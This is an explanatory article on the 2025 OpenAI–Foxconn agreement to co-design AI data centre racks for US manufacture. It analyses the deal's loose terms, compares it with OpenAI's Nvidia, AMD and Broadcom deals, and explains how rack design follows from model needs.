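# The OpenAI and Foxconn agreement to design and build AI data centre hardware in the United States

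## The announcement, the two companies and the hardware

On 20 November 2025 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, and Hon Hai Technology Group, the Taiwanese manufacturer better known as Foxconn, announced that they would design racks for AI data centres together and prepare to make them at Foxconn's US plants (OpenAI, 2025). An AI server rack is a cabinet of chips, cables, power and cooling gear that works as a single computing system. OpenAI contributes its view of the hardware that future AI models will need, and Foxconn contributes engineers and factories. OpenAI may test the systems early and may buy them, but it has not promised to.

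Many accounts date the agreement to 21 November, and 20 November is also correct. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Teams With Foxconn to Design AI Data Center Hardware* (2025) is time-stamped 1:12 a.m. UTC on the 21st, when it was still the 20th across the mainland United States and just after 9 a.m. in Taipei, where Foxconn was holding its annual technology show.

### A manufacturer and a possible customer

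Foxconn is a contract manufacturer, meaning it makes products that other companies sell or use under their own names. It assembles about 70% of Apple's iPhones and also works for Microsoft and Amazon, according to Fortune's *Hon Hai Precision Industry* (2026). Founded in 1974, it employs roughly 650,000 people. In its last financial year it made a profit of $6.1 billion on revenue of $260 billion, a margin of 2.3%. Margins in contract manufacturing tend to be thin because the customer owns the brand and sets the retail price, so Foxconn has a reason to sell more than assembly. Its chairman, Young Liu, told investors in November 2025 that the company wanted to offer "one-stop" AI systems and expected them to raise its gross margin, according to Focus Taiwan's *Hon Hai in talks with OpenAI on data center cooperation* (2025).

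AI has already changed Foxconn's business. At the company's technology show in October 2023, Liu appeared on stage with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, who showed a sketch of what he called an "AI factory", a data centre that turns data into intelligence (Fortune, 2023). In 2025 Foxconn's cloud and networking division, which includes AI servers, outsold consumer electronics for the first full year, with 40% of sales against 38%, according to Focus Taiwan's *Foxconn expects Q1 AI server rack shipments to grow at rapid pace* (2026). By the third quarter of 2026 the shares were 54% and 29%, according to Morningstar's *Foxconn Maintains Strong Earnings Growth on Resilient AI, Tech Hardware Demand* (2026).

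Foxconn is now Nvidia's biggest server maker and Apple's top iPhone assembler (The Straits Times, *Taiwan’s Foxconn bullish on outlook but warns about supply chain tightness*, 2026). It has about 40% of the world market for AI servers and, according to *Foxconn targets 50% control of global AI server market* (Udinmwen, 2026), is aiming for half.

OpenAI is much younger and smaller than Foxconn. It started in San Francisco in 2015, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, expected annualised revenue of just over $20 billion by the end of 2025, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI and Taiwan's Foxconn to partner in AI hardware design and manufacturing* (2025). Above all, it needs computing power, both to train models (the long calculation that produces a model) and to run them for users. Its plans for new computing cost many times its revenue.

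OpenAI uses far more computing than it owns. Its main construction programme is Stargate, a set of large data centres it is developing with partners such as the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) notes that Oracle owns the chips at the New Mexico site and OpenAI uses them. OpenAI has moved further towards renting since it signed with Foxconn. Hsiao (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing*, described the lease, then under discussion, as sealing a "pivot from building to renting compute". In August 2026 Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reported that OpenAI had leased a campus of that size from SoftBank's energy company. A smaller supplier, TensorWave, will provide OpenAI with 457 megawatts of capacity over six years, using chips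 from Nvidia's rival AMD, according to Dina (2026) in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*. This matters for the Foxconn agreement because a company that rents its computing seldom buys racks itself.

### What an AI data centre contains

An accelerator is a chip that does most of the arithmetic in training or running an AI model. The most common type is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which was first used to draw images for video games and suits AI because it performs thousands of simple calculations at once. A leading model is far too large for one accelerator, so engineers spread the work over many of them. Most of the remaining hardware supplies those chips with data and electricity and removes their heat.

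An AI server is a complete computer in a flat metal tray, with a few accelerators on a circuit board alongside ordinary processors, memory and network connections. A rack holds a stack of these trays. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a current design when OpenAI and Foxconn made their announcement, links 72 GPUs in one rack so closely that software can treat them almost as one large machine. The data centre is the building or campus that houses rows of racks, the network between them, and the electrical and cooling plant.

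According to I-Connect007's *Hon Hai Tech Day 2025 Opens to Showcase Foxconn's Powerful Partnerships* (2025), Foxconn is investing $1.4 billion in its own computing centre, with 10,000 Nvidia GPUs in racks of this design. At 72 GPUs to a rack, the centre needs about 139 racks. It would be large for a company or a university but is small compared with the sites OpenAI uses.

Those larger sites are measured by their electrical power, in gigawatts. A gigawatt is one billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Power is a convenient measure partly because chips change so fast. A thousand accelerators from 2026 do much more work than a thousand from 2022, so the number of chips is a poor guide to capacity. Floor area is no better, because one rack can hold ten times the computing of another. Electricity also limits the size of a site. A developer has to secure it before anything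 can run, and the size of the grid connection or power plant caps the number of racks, whatever their make. The main alternative is to express computing capacity as an equivalent number of one familiar chip. Epoch AI, for example, projects that the New Mexico site will hold the equivalent of about 5.1 million H100s, an Nvidia accelerator from 2022, by the end of 2028.

If a rack and its share of the cooling draw 125 kilowatts, a gigawatt runs 8,000 racks, or 576,000 accelerators at 72 per rack. Data centres of all kinds used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, according to a US Department of Energy figure cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026). That is an average draw of around 20 gigawatts, and a single 10-gigawatt campus at full power would use half as much. OpenAI's overall pledge for Stargate was also 10 gigawatts at first. Nearly a year into the programme, the company wrote in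 *Strengthening the US AI supply chain* that its planned capacity was "well over halfway" to that total.

### Who designs, makes, buys and runs each layer

Few companies work on more than one or two of these layers. The table lists the usual roles, with examples mostly from OpenAI's supply chain.

| Layer | Who designs it | Who makes it | Who buys or runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Nvidia or AMD; OpenAI with Broadcom for its own chip | A chip foundry such as TSMC | Usually the company that buys the finished rack |
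| Server and rack | The chip designer and the rack maker, sometimes with a large customer | Foxconn, Quanta | Cloud companies such as Oracle |
| Data centre | The developer and the cloud company | Construction and power contractors | A cloud company runs it; OpenAI uses the computing |

OpenAI has chosen TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs. Tu and Hsiao report in *OpenAI CEO rumored to secure AI chip and server supply* that OpenAI set up a chip design team in 2024 and is working with the American firm Broadcom on an accelerator for TSMC to produce, so that OpenAI depends less on Nvidia.

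The boundary between designing and making is least clear at the rack. Under a June 2026 agreement between Foxconn and Intel to develop AI systems together, Intel was to contribute processor designs, chip technology and software, while Foxconn was to contribute manufacturing, system integration and installation experience (Lee, 2026, *Foxconn and Intel team up to build AI systems*). Handing work from one layer to the next also takes time. In October 2026, a Google Cloud executive said that getting from chip supply to a working data centre traditionally takes 12 to 18 months, and that Google and Foxconn hope to cut this to about six (Liao, 2026, *Google, Foxconn aims to cut AI infrastructure deployment to six months*).

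OpenAI is normally the user at the end of this chain. Foxconn is the largest supplier of Oracle's AI servers, and Oracle was OpenAI's partner at three of the five Stargate sites planned in autumn 2025, so Foxconn was very likely building machines for OpenAI indirectly well before November 2025. The agreement adds direct contact between OpenAI, which runs the models, and Foxconn, which builds the racks, while the design is still open.

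### From Altman's visit to the announcement

Altman flew to Taiwan on 30 September 2025. *OpenAI CEO Reportedly Meets Foxconn, TSMC, Heads to Korea* (TrendForce, 2025) reports that he discussed Stargate with Foxconn and the production of OpenAI's own chips with TSMC, based on unnamed sources cited by the Taiwanese newspaper Economic Daily News. A later article, *Foxconn confirms OpenAI partnership, doubling down on trillion-dollar compute race* (Chen, 2025), places the trip in 2024, which appears to be a mistake because TrendForce covered the visit the day after it happened.

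In mid-October, Liu himself told reporters that he had met Altman at Foxconn's headquarters to talk about possible joint work, and Foxconn's shares jumped, according to Investing.com's *Foxconn shares surge after chairman reveals OpenAI meeting* (2025). Liu gave no details of what they had discussed.

Liu went further on Foxconn's earnings call of 12 November. He said that Foxconn was in talks with OpenAI about data centres and would give details at Hon Hai Tech Day, the company's technology show, on 21 November. BNN Bloomberg reported that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Liu also told investors that Altman wanted to build one gigawatt of computing every week, which at current prices meant a market of roughly $50 billion a week. Over a year this comes to $2.6 trillion, ten times Foxconn's annual revenue. At that pace, OpenAI would take about 20 weeks to add as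 much capacity as all US data centres drew on average in 2023. The figure is close to useless as a forecast of orders, but it does explain why a manufacturer might want to be involved in OpenAI's plans early, even without a sale.

On 21 November Foxconn issued its own statement. The passages that Focus Taiwan's *Foxconn to work with OpenAI, Intrinsic on AI development in U.S* (2025) quotes from it match OpenAI's statement almost word for word. Altman appeared at the Taipei show by video rather than in person. FTV News' *Hon Hai announces heavyweight int’l collabs at annual Tech Day* (2025) described the video as pre-recorded. In it he gave scarcity as the motive: "Demand for critical components for AI infrastructure is already far outpacing supply." He added that Foxconn would use what it learned from OpenAI to design and prototype equipment that US factories could make, according to a CNBC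 report that Vietnam Star republished.

On the same day as the OpenAI agreement, Foxconn also announced a joint venture with Intrinsic, the robotics company of Google's parent Alphabet, and gave Nvidia's executives a large part of the morning. Liu told CNBC that Foxconn works with competing companies because whichever AI models win, their makers "all need hardware", and whichever chip wins will need suppliers of systems and components. Kirk Yang, who teaches finance at National Taiwan University, said OpenAI needs partners that can manufacture new products and bring them to market quickly, and that Foxconn is "probably the strongest" it could find.

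The two companies named three areas of work:

- OpenAI and Foxconn will co-design several generations of AI data centre racks in parallel, which means that the future user and the manufacturer settle each design together before production starts.
- They will rework the rack so that factories across the United States can make it, with a wider choice of chips, more domestic suppliers and more local assembly and testing.
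- Foxconn will make cabling, networking, cooling and power equipment for AI data centres in the United States.

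## What the agreement commits each side to

The public terms come from OpenAI's short announcement of 20 November 2025 and Foxconn's nearly identical statement. They don't require either company to pay the other.

### The published terms

OpenAI describes the subject of the agreement as "design work and U.S. manufacturing readiness". Foxconn could be ready to make racks without ever making one. OpenAI will "share insight into emerging hardware needs across the AI industry", which Foxconn will use to design hardware to be made at its US plants. Because that phrase covers the whole industry, OpenAI has not promised to specify racks for its own use.

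Later in its announcement, OpenAI describes a larger role for itself. It says the two companies will "co-design, engineer, and develop" several generations of racks using OpenAI's infrastructure roadmap, which is its plan for the computing it will need and when. This could mean that OpenAI will work out rack layouts with Foxconn, or only that it will advise Foxconn on future needs, which would take far less work. OpenAI gives no budget, staffing or number of generations.

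According to OpenAI's announcement, the agreement contains no "purchase commitments or financial obligations". OpenAI has therefore made no binding promise to buy a stated quantity or pay a stated sum. On an ordinary reading, the absence of "financial obligations" also rules out a design fee, a deposit to hold factory capacity and a penalty if OpenAI withdraws. The wording seems to cover Foxconn as well, which has not promised to spend any particular amount. Bloomberg Law reported only that there were no "specific" purchase commitments, but OpenAI's own wording is broader and is the better guide. OpenAI also calls this an "initial agreement", so a firmer contract could follow, but neither side is obliged to sign one.

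In return for its insight, OpenAI receives "early access to evaluate these systems and an option to purchase them". An option to purchase is a right to buy without a duty to buy. It normally binds only the seller, who has to deliver if the buyer uses the option on the agreed terms.

Foxconn's firmest commitment is to make components. OpenAI writes that Foxconn "will manufacture" cabling, networking, cooling and power equipment in the United States. But the companies give no volume, date or plant, and OpenAI does not commit to buying the equipment.

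### What the companies have not published

An option on a company's shares normally states a price, a quantity and a last date, and those terms largely determine its value. OpenAI and Foxconn have published none of them for the racks. They have also left out who owns the designs and whether either company may do the same work with someone else. Each gap could change what the agreement is worth:

- With a fixed price, OpenAI would gain whenever the market price of racks rose above it. If Foxconn may charge the going rate, OpenAI saves nothing and gains at most a place in the queue.
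- A right to buy 50 racks for a trial would hardly affect Foxconn's planning. A right to buy 8,000, enough for about a gigawatt, would affect it a great deal.
- A short option forces OpenAI to decide soon after its tests. A long one lets OpenAI wait, possibly while Foxconn keeps capacity free.
- Nothing in the public terms stops Foxconn from selling the same racks to OpenAI's competitors, or stops OpenAI from designing racks with another manufacturer.
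- If OpenAI owned the designs, it could take them to a rival such as Quanta. If Foxconn owned them, it could offer racks that OpenAI had helped to shape to anyone.

The private contract may settle the terms, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's "option to purchase" is a valuable claim on scarce equipment or little more than a chance to become a customer.

### What each side gains

OpenAI gets a say in the design while moving a component only takes an engineer some time. The same change is much more expensive once Foxconn has ordered tooling and parts. OpenAI can benefit from this say even if it never uses its option to buy the racks. It rents most of its computing, so a cloud company such as Oracle could buy them and run OpenAI's models on them.

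OpenAI may also get higher priority for Foxconn's production. Liu said in November 2025 that Foxconn could build nearly 1,000 AI server racks a week, according to TrendForce's *Foxconn Teams Up With OpenAI on AI Hardware*. At 8,000 racks to a gigawatt, Foxconn would need about eight weeks of its entire output to equip one gigawatt. OpenAI plans in tens of gigawatts, so it has good reason to tell Foxconn its needs early. OpenAI writes that the work will help to "secure capacity for long-term growth", but the published terms reserve no capacity for it.

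OpenAI pays no stated price under the agreement, but its engineers have to spend time on the work, and it has to reveal part of its roadmap to Foxconn. TrendForce notes that Foxconn also works directly with Google, Amazon's cloud division and Microsoft. Google's models compete with OpenAI's, and unless a confidentiality clause prevents it, some of what Foxconn learns from OpenAI could be used in Google's server racks.

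Foxconn mainly gains information. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei, whose report TrendForce summarised, described the company as moving from an indirect supplier of OpenAI to a direct collaborator. Nikkei's sources expected Foxconn to get a clearer view of what end users think of AI racks, which would help it develop rack designs faster. Until then, much of that feedback would have had to pass through the cloud companies and chip designers between Foxconn and OpenAI. Kachwala, writing for Reuters, also said the benefit to Foxconn was insight into the computing needs of large AI companies. This is commercially valuable because a manufacturer has to order parts and prepare production lines well before its customers place firm orders. Storyboard18, an Indian trade publication, also saw a longer-term motive in Foxconn's wish to depend less on assembling iPhones.

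### Foxconn's risk, in an invented example

Because OpenAI can decline to buy, Foxconn bears most of the risk of preparing production. An example in which all the amounts are invented shows how large that risk might be. Neither company has published comparable figures.

Suppose that Foxconn has to spend $200 million to prepare a production line for a new rack. If OpenAI buys, Foxconn earns $500 million from the line after the cost of making the racks. If OpenAI declines, Foxconn sells what it can to other customers and earns $120 million. Let *p* be the probability that OpenAI buys. Foxconn's expected return, in millions of dollars, is

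500*p* + 120(1 − *p*) = 120 + 380*p*

Foxconn breaks even when this equals its outlay of 200, so 380*p* = 80 and *p* is about 21%. If the line is worth nothing to other customers, the condition becomes 500*p* = 200 and *p* has to reach 40%. The more other customers would pay, the less Foxconn depends on OpenAI:

| Return from other buyers if OpenAI declines | Foxconn's loss if OpenAI declines | Probability of a purchase at which Foxconn breaks even |
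|---|---|---|
| $0 | $200 million | 40% |
| $120 million | $80 million | 21% |
| $160 million | $40 million | 12% |
| $200 million | $0 | 0% |

A rack that suits many customers therefore protects Foxconn, but it may suit OpenAI less well. Suppose that a more general design raises the return from other buyers from $120 million to $160 million but cuts the return from a purchase by OpenAI from $500 million to $400 million. The general design then has the higher expected return only when *p* is below about 29%. So OpenAI's freedom to walk away has a drawback for OpenAI, because the less likely Foxconn thinks a purchase is, the more reason it has to build for the whole market rather than for OpenAI. The companies' plan to source "more chipsets" is consistent with this, because a rack that accepts several makes of chip has more possible buyers.

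Early evaluation can reduce the risk further. Suppose that the first $20 million of the $200 million pays for a prototype, and that OpenAI tests it and gives a firm answer before Foxconn spends the rest. If OpenAI refused, Foxconn would stop, because spending another $180 million would earn it only $120 million. It would lose only the $20 million, and it would break even if the probability of an order were just over 6%. This works only if OpenAI's answer is firm, because favourable test results without an order would leave Foxconn to decide on the remaining $180 million under almost the same uncertainty as before.

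Foxconn is large enough that it could absorb these losses. It has said that it will invest $2 billion to $3 billion a year in AI, so the hypothetical line would use 7% to 10% of one year's budget. But working on several generations in parallel means risking several such investments at once, and a change in OpenAI's plans could cause losses on all of them.

### The agreements with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom

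In the two months before the Foxconn announcement, OpenAI announced three much larger hardware agreements, together covering at least 26 gigawatts. Some bind the companies much more firmly than others.

Nvidia's agreement with OpenAI came first, on 22 September 2025. OpenAI (2025) called it a letter of intent, a document that sets out a deal companies hope to make, usually without binding them to it. OpenAI was to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, starting in the second half of 2026. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as each gigawatt went into service. The companies expected to finalise the details within weeks.

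Nvidia and OpenAI had still not signed a definitive agreement two months later. On 19 November, the day before OpenAI announced its work with Foxconn, Nvidia said in a quarterly report that there was "no assurance" of definitive agreements with OpenAI (Newsio, *Nvidia says there’s ‘no assurance’ of final agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, confirmed on 2 December that the companies still had no final contract, according to Fortune (2025). Early in 2026, the planned $100 billion investment became a $30 billion shareholding, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

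In August 2026 Nvidia offered support in another form, agreeing to spend up to $105 billion to back the Ohio campus that OpenAI is leasing. OpenAI has secured up to about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity there, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026), and the first 800 megawatts should be ready by 2028. This support also appears to have shrunk before the deal was signed. Three days earlier, *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) reported that Nvidia had cut its backstop, a promise to step in if OpenAI cannot pay, from $250 billion to under $120 billion.

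AMD and OpenAI went further in their agreement of 6 October 2025, which OpenAI (2025) called definitive, the usual term for a final contract rather than a preliminary one. It covers 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs over several generations, and installation of the first gigawatt is due to start in the second half of 2026. It is less clear how much of this OpenAI must buy. Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026) reports a binding commitment for the first gigawatt.

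To encourage OpenAI to buy the rest, AMD gave it a warrant, a right to buy newly issued shares at a set price. OpenAI can buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, for one cent each. It earns that right in stages, the first when it has deployed the initial gigawatt and the last when purchases reach 6 gigawatts. AMD's share price also has to reach a series of targets. The highest is $600, roughly three times the price at the time, according to *OpenAI Strengthens Ties With AMD*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. At $600 a share, OpenAI would pay $1.6 million for stock worth $96 billion. AMD has published the price, quantity and main conditions of this option, but OpenAI and Foxconn have published no such terms for the racks.

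In November 2026, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, named OpenAI among the customers that had brought their first racks of AMD's new Helios design into service, according to Kovar (2026) in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*. Dina (2026) reported in *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity* that the first part of TensorWave's 457 megawatts should come online in the first half of 2027 and all of it by early 2028. Nexithon Technologies points out that TensorWave has not made clear whether this capacity counts towards the 6 gigawatts.

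The Broadcom agreement, announced on 13 October 2025, covers 10 gigawatts of accelerators that OpenAI designs itself. According to OpenAI (2025), the companies already had agreements on developing and supplying the accelerators, and had signed a term sheet for the racks that would hold them. A term sheet outlines the main points of a contract and is usually not binding in itself. Broadcom was to begin installing racks in the second half of 2026 and finish by the end of 2029.

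OpenAI and Broadcom presented the chip, called Jalapeño, in June 2026. They took nine months to get from the start of the design to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory, according to ANI's *OpenAI, Broadcom Launch Jalapeno AI Chip for LLM Inference* (2026). Deployment was to start by the end of 2026. Su said in November that OpenAI had chosen AMD's ordinary processors to work alongside OpenAI's first custom accelerators, so at least part of the surrounding server had been settled by then.

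| Partner | Size announced in 2025 | Form in 2025 | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | At least 10 gigawatts; investment of up to $100 billion | Letter of intent | $30 billion shareholding; up to $105 billion to support the Ohio campus |
| AMD | 6 gigawatts | Definitive agreement with a share warrant | First racks in service |
| Broadcom | 10 gigawatts | Term sheet for racks, supply agreements for the chip | Chip unveiled; deployment due to start by the end of 2026 |

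Nvidia's letter of intent changed most and the definitive agreement has held up best, as their legal forms would suggest, though three cases are too few to establish a rule. A $30 billion investment did follow Nvidia's letter, but the case shows that a preliminary document can be a poor guide to the final deal.

The Foxconn agreement is looser than any of these. It sets no target in gigawatts or dollars, and it lacks the financial incentives that Nvidia and AMD offered. In October 2025, Converge Digest, a publication on data networks, contrasted those incentives with the Broadcom deal. It found no disclosed payments or shares in that deal and saw it as closer to traditional joint engineering and purchasing. The Foxconn agreement resembles the engineering part of the Broadcom deal, without the purchasing.

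### Publicity and early design work

Because the agreement is so loose, critics could say the announcement was mostly publicity. Newsio's report on Nvidia's filing stressed the difference between an announcement and a contract, and on paper that difference is greater for Foxconn. Both companies also stood to gain from the news itself. Foxconn's shares had jumped in October just because Liu had met Altman, and the November announcement gave the company a famous partner to present at its own technology show. OpenAI could show progress on an enormous building plan. According to Kachwala, Altman had spoken of a commitment to spend $1.4 trillion, about 70 times the annualised revenue he expected at the end of 2025, on 30 gigawatts of computing. A news report on LexisNexis cited estimates that OpenAI had signed about $1 trillion of infrastructure deals that year. Readers who had seen such totals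 could easily mistake any new partnership for another large order.

Under the published terms, Foxconn is not investing in OpenAI, and OpenAI is not promising to spend anything with Foxconn. The agreement therefore does not create the "circular revenue" that some analysts saw as a risk in the Nvidia plan, according to Converge Digest. Their concern was that Nvidia would invest in OpenAI and OpenAI would spend the money on Nvidia's hardware, making demand look stronger than it is.

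There are also practical reasons to begin without a commitment. Nobody can sensibly fix a price for a rack whose chips, power needs and layout are still undecided, and an early order could lock OpenAI into a design that its next models outgrow. OpenAI's history with AMD offers a precedent. *OpenAI Strengthens Ties With AMD* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI contributed to the design of AMD's MI300X accelerator. OpenAI used that chip and a later one on a limited scale before it signed for 6 gigawatts, and it traces the partnership back to the MI300X.

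The announcement's wording also suggests that it was more than publicity. OpenAI disclosed the lack of purchase commitments in the opening paragraph, whereas it had led the Nvidia announcement with 10 gigawatts and $100 billion. A company that wanted readers to imagine a large order would probably have made that disclosure less prominent. The design work may well be real, but OpenAI's earlier deal with AMD does not make an order from Foxconn likely. OpenAI was already using AMD's accelerators when it signed that deal, and AMD offered it up to a tenth of the company to buy large quantities of their successors. Foxconn had no finished rack from this collaboration and, as far as the published terms show, offered no comparable inducement.

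## How an AI server rack is designed, and what OpenAI could add

OpenAI can influence only the parts of a rack's design that are not yet fixed when its engineers see it. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to the GB300 NVL72, is a useful example because it is new and Nvidia has published much of its design. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that it had begun shipping the racks and that cloud companies including Oracle and Microsoft were running them, according to 钛媒体's *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录*.

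### Inside a current rack

The rack holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, the ordinary processors that feed data to the GPUs and run other software. Both sit in 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs, two CPUs and the network cards that link the tray to the rest of the data centre. Nvidia says the rack has 1.3 million components and weighs roughly 4,000 pounds (1.8 tonnes). In a June 2026 data sheet, Nvidia counts 1,296 chips in the rack, a total that covers its own chips and the GPUs' memory.

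Nine more trays hold only switches. Together with a spine of about 5,000 copper cables at the back, they form the scale-up network, the fast links between the rack's GPUs. Each GPU can exchange 3.6 terabytes of data a second through it. Copper can carry signals this fast only a short distance, so the trays have to sit close together. *Case Study* (Norton, 2025) showed that Nvidia put the switch trays in the middle of the two previous racks, GB200 and GB300, with ten compute trays above them and eight below. A slimmer standard tray height shortened the stack of 27 trays by about 12 centimetres, which improved the signal.

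Packing the GPUs this tightly concentrates their heat and demand for electricity. Power shelves convert the building's alternating current to direct current at about 50 volts, and a busbar, a metal conductor running along the rack, carries that current to the trays. According to Nvidia's *Hardware*, a manual page for the GB200 system, the GB200 rack draws about 120 kilowatts and has eight power shelves of 33 kilowatts each. Four shelves can supply 132 kilowatts, so the rack can run on half of them. Liquid flows through metal plates on the GPUs and CPUs to remove their heat. Fans cool the network and storage parts of a GB200 tray, but a Vera Rubin tray has no fans.

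Nvidia's specifications for the GB200 rack, set beside those for Vera Rubin, show what two years changed.

| | GB200 NVL72 (2024) | Vera Rubin NVL72 (2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 72 | 72 | None |
| GPU memory | 13.4 terabytes | 20.7 terabytes | 1.5 times |
| Speed of that memory | 576 terabytes a second | 1,580 terabytes a second | 2.7 times |
| Scale-up network | 130 terabytes a second | 260 terabytes a second | 2 times |
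| Peak 4-bit arithmetic | 1.44 exaflops | 3.6 exaflops | 2.5 times |
| Power | About 120 kilowatts | Up to 227 kilowatts | 1.9 times |
| Busbar capacity | 1,400 amperes | Up to 5,000 amperes | 3.6 times |
| Cooling | Liquid and air | Liquid only | |

An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. GB300, which came between these two, kept the 18 compute trays and nine switch trays and has six or eight power shelves, according to Lenovo, which sells a version of it. The number of GPUs has stayed the same for three generations, while almost everything else has grown, at very different rates. For instance, memory speed has risen much more than memory capacity, which helps some models more than others.

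The 227 kilowatts listed for a Vera Rubin rack in Nvidia's power guide is a planning figure for the highest GPU setting. The wiring and cooling at the rack have to handle that load, but it is not a forecast of what the rack will draw in use. Nvidia's *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview* lists 330 kilowatts for the same rack and does not explain the difference. The lower number fits better with Nvidia's latest rack standard, which supports up to 250 kilowatts, according to 凤凰网's *OCP峰会：英伟达开放Vera Rubin架构助力全球AI工厂* (2026).

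The facilities design also describes an example site where 1,536 GPU racks and their cooling use 240 megawatts, or 156 kilowatts per rack. At that rate, a gigawatt would power about 6,400 racks, compared with 8,000 at 125 kilowatts each. A site with a fixed power supply can therefore run fewer new racks than old ones, though each new rack does far more computing.

### From a model to a rack

A model consists mainly of parameters, a very large set of numbers that the GPUs have to hold in memory. In one of its projections, Nvidia assumes a model with ten trillion parameters. At four bits (half a byte) each, they take up 5 terabytes. The parameters alone therefore need 18 Rubin GPUs, which have 288 gigabytes of memory each, or 27 GPUs on GB200, which has about 186 gigabytes per GPU.

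Serving the model to users takes more memory, because the GPUs store intermediate results for each conversation instead of recalculating them for every new word. Suppose, for illustration, that a long conversation needs 10 gigabytes. After loading the model's parameters, a Vera Rubin rack has room for about 1,570 such conversations and a GB200 rack for about 840. The newer rack could therefore handle nearly 1.9 times as many conversations with 1.5 times the memory. For a smaller model the gain would be closer to 1.5, so a designer needs to know the model's size to judge how much extra memory would help.

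Training needs even more memory. A common method stores about 16 bytes for each parameter, including the corrections that training applies to it. At that rate, ten trillion parameters take 160 terabytes, which fills eight Vera Rubin racks or twelve GB200 racks before engineers load any training data.

Memory speed limits how fast the model can answer. To produce each token, a word or a piece of one, the GPUs must read parameters from memory. Reading all 5 terabytes takes at least 3.2 milliseconds on a Vera Rubin rack and 8.7 on GB200, which caps output at about 316 and 115 tokens a second for each user. Many large models avoid part of this delay with a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token. The GPUs still have to hold the rest, so this design needs a lot of memory relative to the arithmetic it does.

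How many GPUs a rack should link depends on how the model's parts exchange data. When engineers split each layer of a model over several GPUs, every GPU may have to send its results to all the others before the next layer can start. Nvidia warns that delays in sending these results leave GPUs idle. Before GB200, Nvidia's fast links joined at most eight GPUs, so a model that needed 18 had to send some of this data over the slower network between servers. Each GPU in a Vera Rubin rack gets 0.4 terabytes a second over that slower network, a ninth of what it gets inside the rack.

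Nvidia plans to link 576 GPUs across eight racks, and later 1,152. Whether these larger groups are worth their cost depends on models that don't exist yet. A single 72-GPU rack is plenty if OpenAI expects to run each copy of a future model on 40 GPUs, but even a very good one will be too small if it expects to need 200.

A rack's value can also depend on how much of its work is training and how much is serving. Nvidia projects that Vera Rubin will train the ten-trillion-parameter model with a quarter as many GPUs as GB200, and will serve a Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, at a tenth of the cost per token. Both figures are preliminary and come from the company selling the rack.

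Serving also tends to need less power than training. In serving tests, Nvidia used software that manages power across racks to cut the power set aside for each Vera Rubin rack from 136 kilowatts to 101 without losing output. A gigawatt used entirely for racks would run 9,900 at 101 kilowatts each, but only 4,400 at the 227-kilowatt ceiling. A site that mainly trains models will draw more power per rack, so its owner should buy fewer racks for the same electricity supply.

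AI agents change the balance of hardware again because they carry out tasks in many steps and run programs along the way, which takes many ordinary processors (CPUs). Nvidia's full Vera Rubin system has 40 racks, but its 1,152 GPUs fill only 16 NVL72 racks, at 72 per rack. The other 24 racks hold CPUs, specialised chips for fast answers, storage and network switches. One CPU rack has 256 processors with 88 cores each, and Nvidia says it can run more than 22,500 separate test environments for agents at once, about one per core.

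OpenAI knows most of these quantities for its own future models earlier than any supplier can. It can estimate how large the models will be, how long their conversations will run and how much of its computing will go to training. OpenAI describes its contribution only as insight into "the needs of today's and future models", so outsiders don't know how much detail Foxconn receives. Foxconn may not need much, because OpenAI could specify the amount of memory, the number of linked GPUs and the share of CPUs it wants without revealing how a model works. This would also reduce the risk that Foxconn's work for OpenAI's competitors exposes OpenAI's plans.

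OpenAI's forecast can still be wrong. After Foxconn has settled a rack's layout, OpenAI's researchers may find a method that needs less memory or more communication between chips. One company's needs also don't reliably predict what the rest of the market will want in three years.

### Why several generations overlap

Nvidia shipped its first GB200 racks in 2024, GB300 in 2025 and Vera Rubin in 2026. A new rack can easily take longer than a year to develop, because engineers have to design it, order tooling, test it and qualify parts suppliers. Suppose it takes 30 months, which is again an invented figure. With a new chip every 12 months, a manufacturer would have two or three racks in development at any time. If it finished each rack before starting the next, it would miss at least every second generation of chips. OpenAI and Foxconn's plan to design several generations in parallel is therefore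 almost necessary.

Nvidia works the same way. It has built a prototype of its planned 576-GPU system, called Polyphe, from GB200 chips, although the finished product will use the later Rubin Ultra. The prototype lets engineers test how eight racks behave as one machine before the final chip is ready. Nvidia is developing Kyber, a new rack that holds 144 GPUs, at the same time.

Racks change faster than buildings, so a developer has to settle the pipes, cables and floor layout of a data centre before knowing every rack that will stand in it. Nvidia advises owners to install enough power, cooling, space and network capacity for the largest number of racks they expect, even if they start with fewer. It has designed Vera Rubin to run on coolant at 45°C, which is warm enough for outside air to do much of the cooling in many climates. If a building can't provide what a later rack needs, its owner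 faces an expensive refit, so rack designers have to work within choices made years earlier.

Manufacturers divide development in different ways, but a typical sequence has five stages. The table shows what a customer such as OpenAI could still influence by testing the rack at each stage.

| Stage | What the engineers do | What early evaluation could still change |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Set the size, power, memory and connections on paper | Almost everything, including how many GPUs to link |
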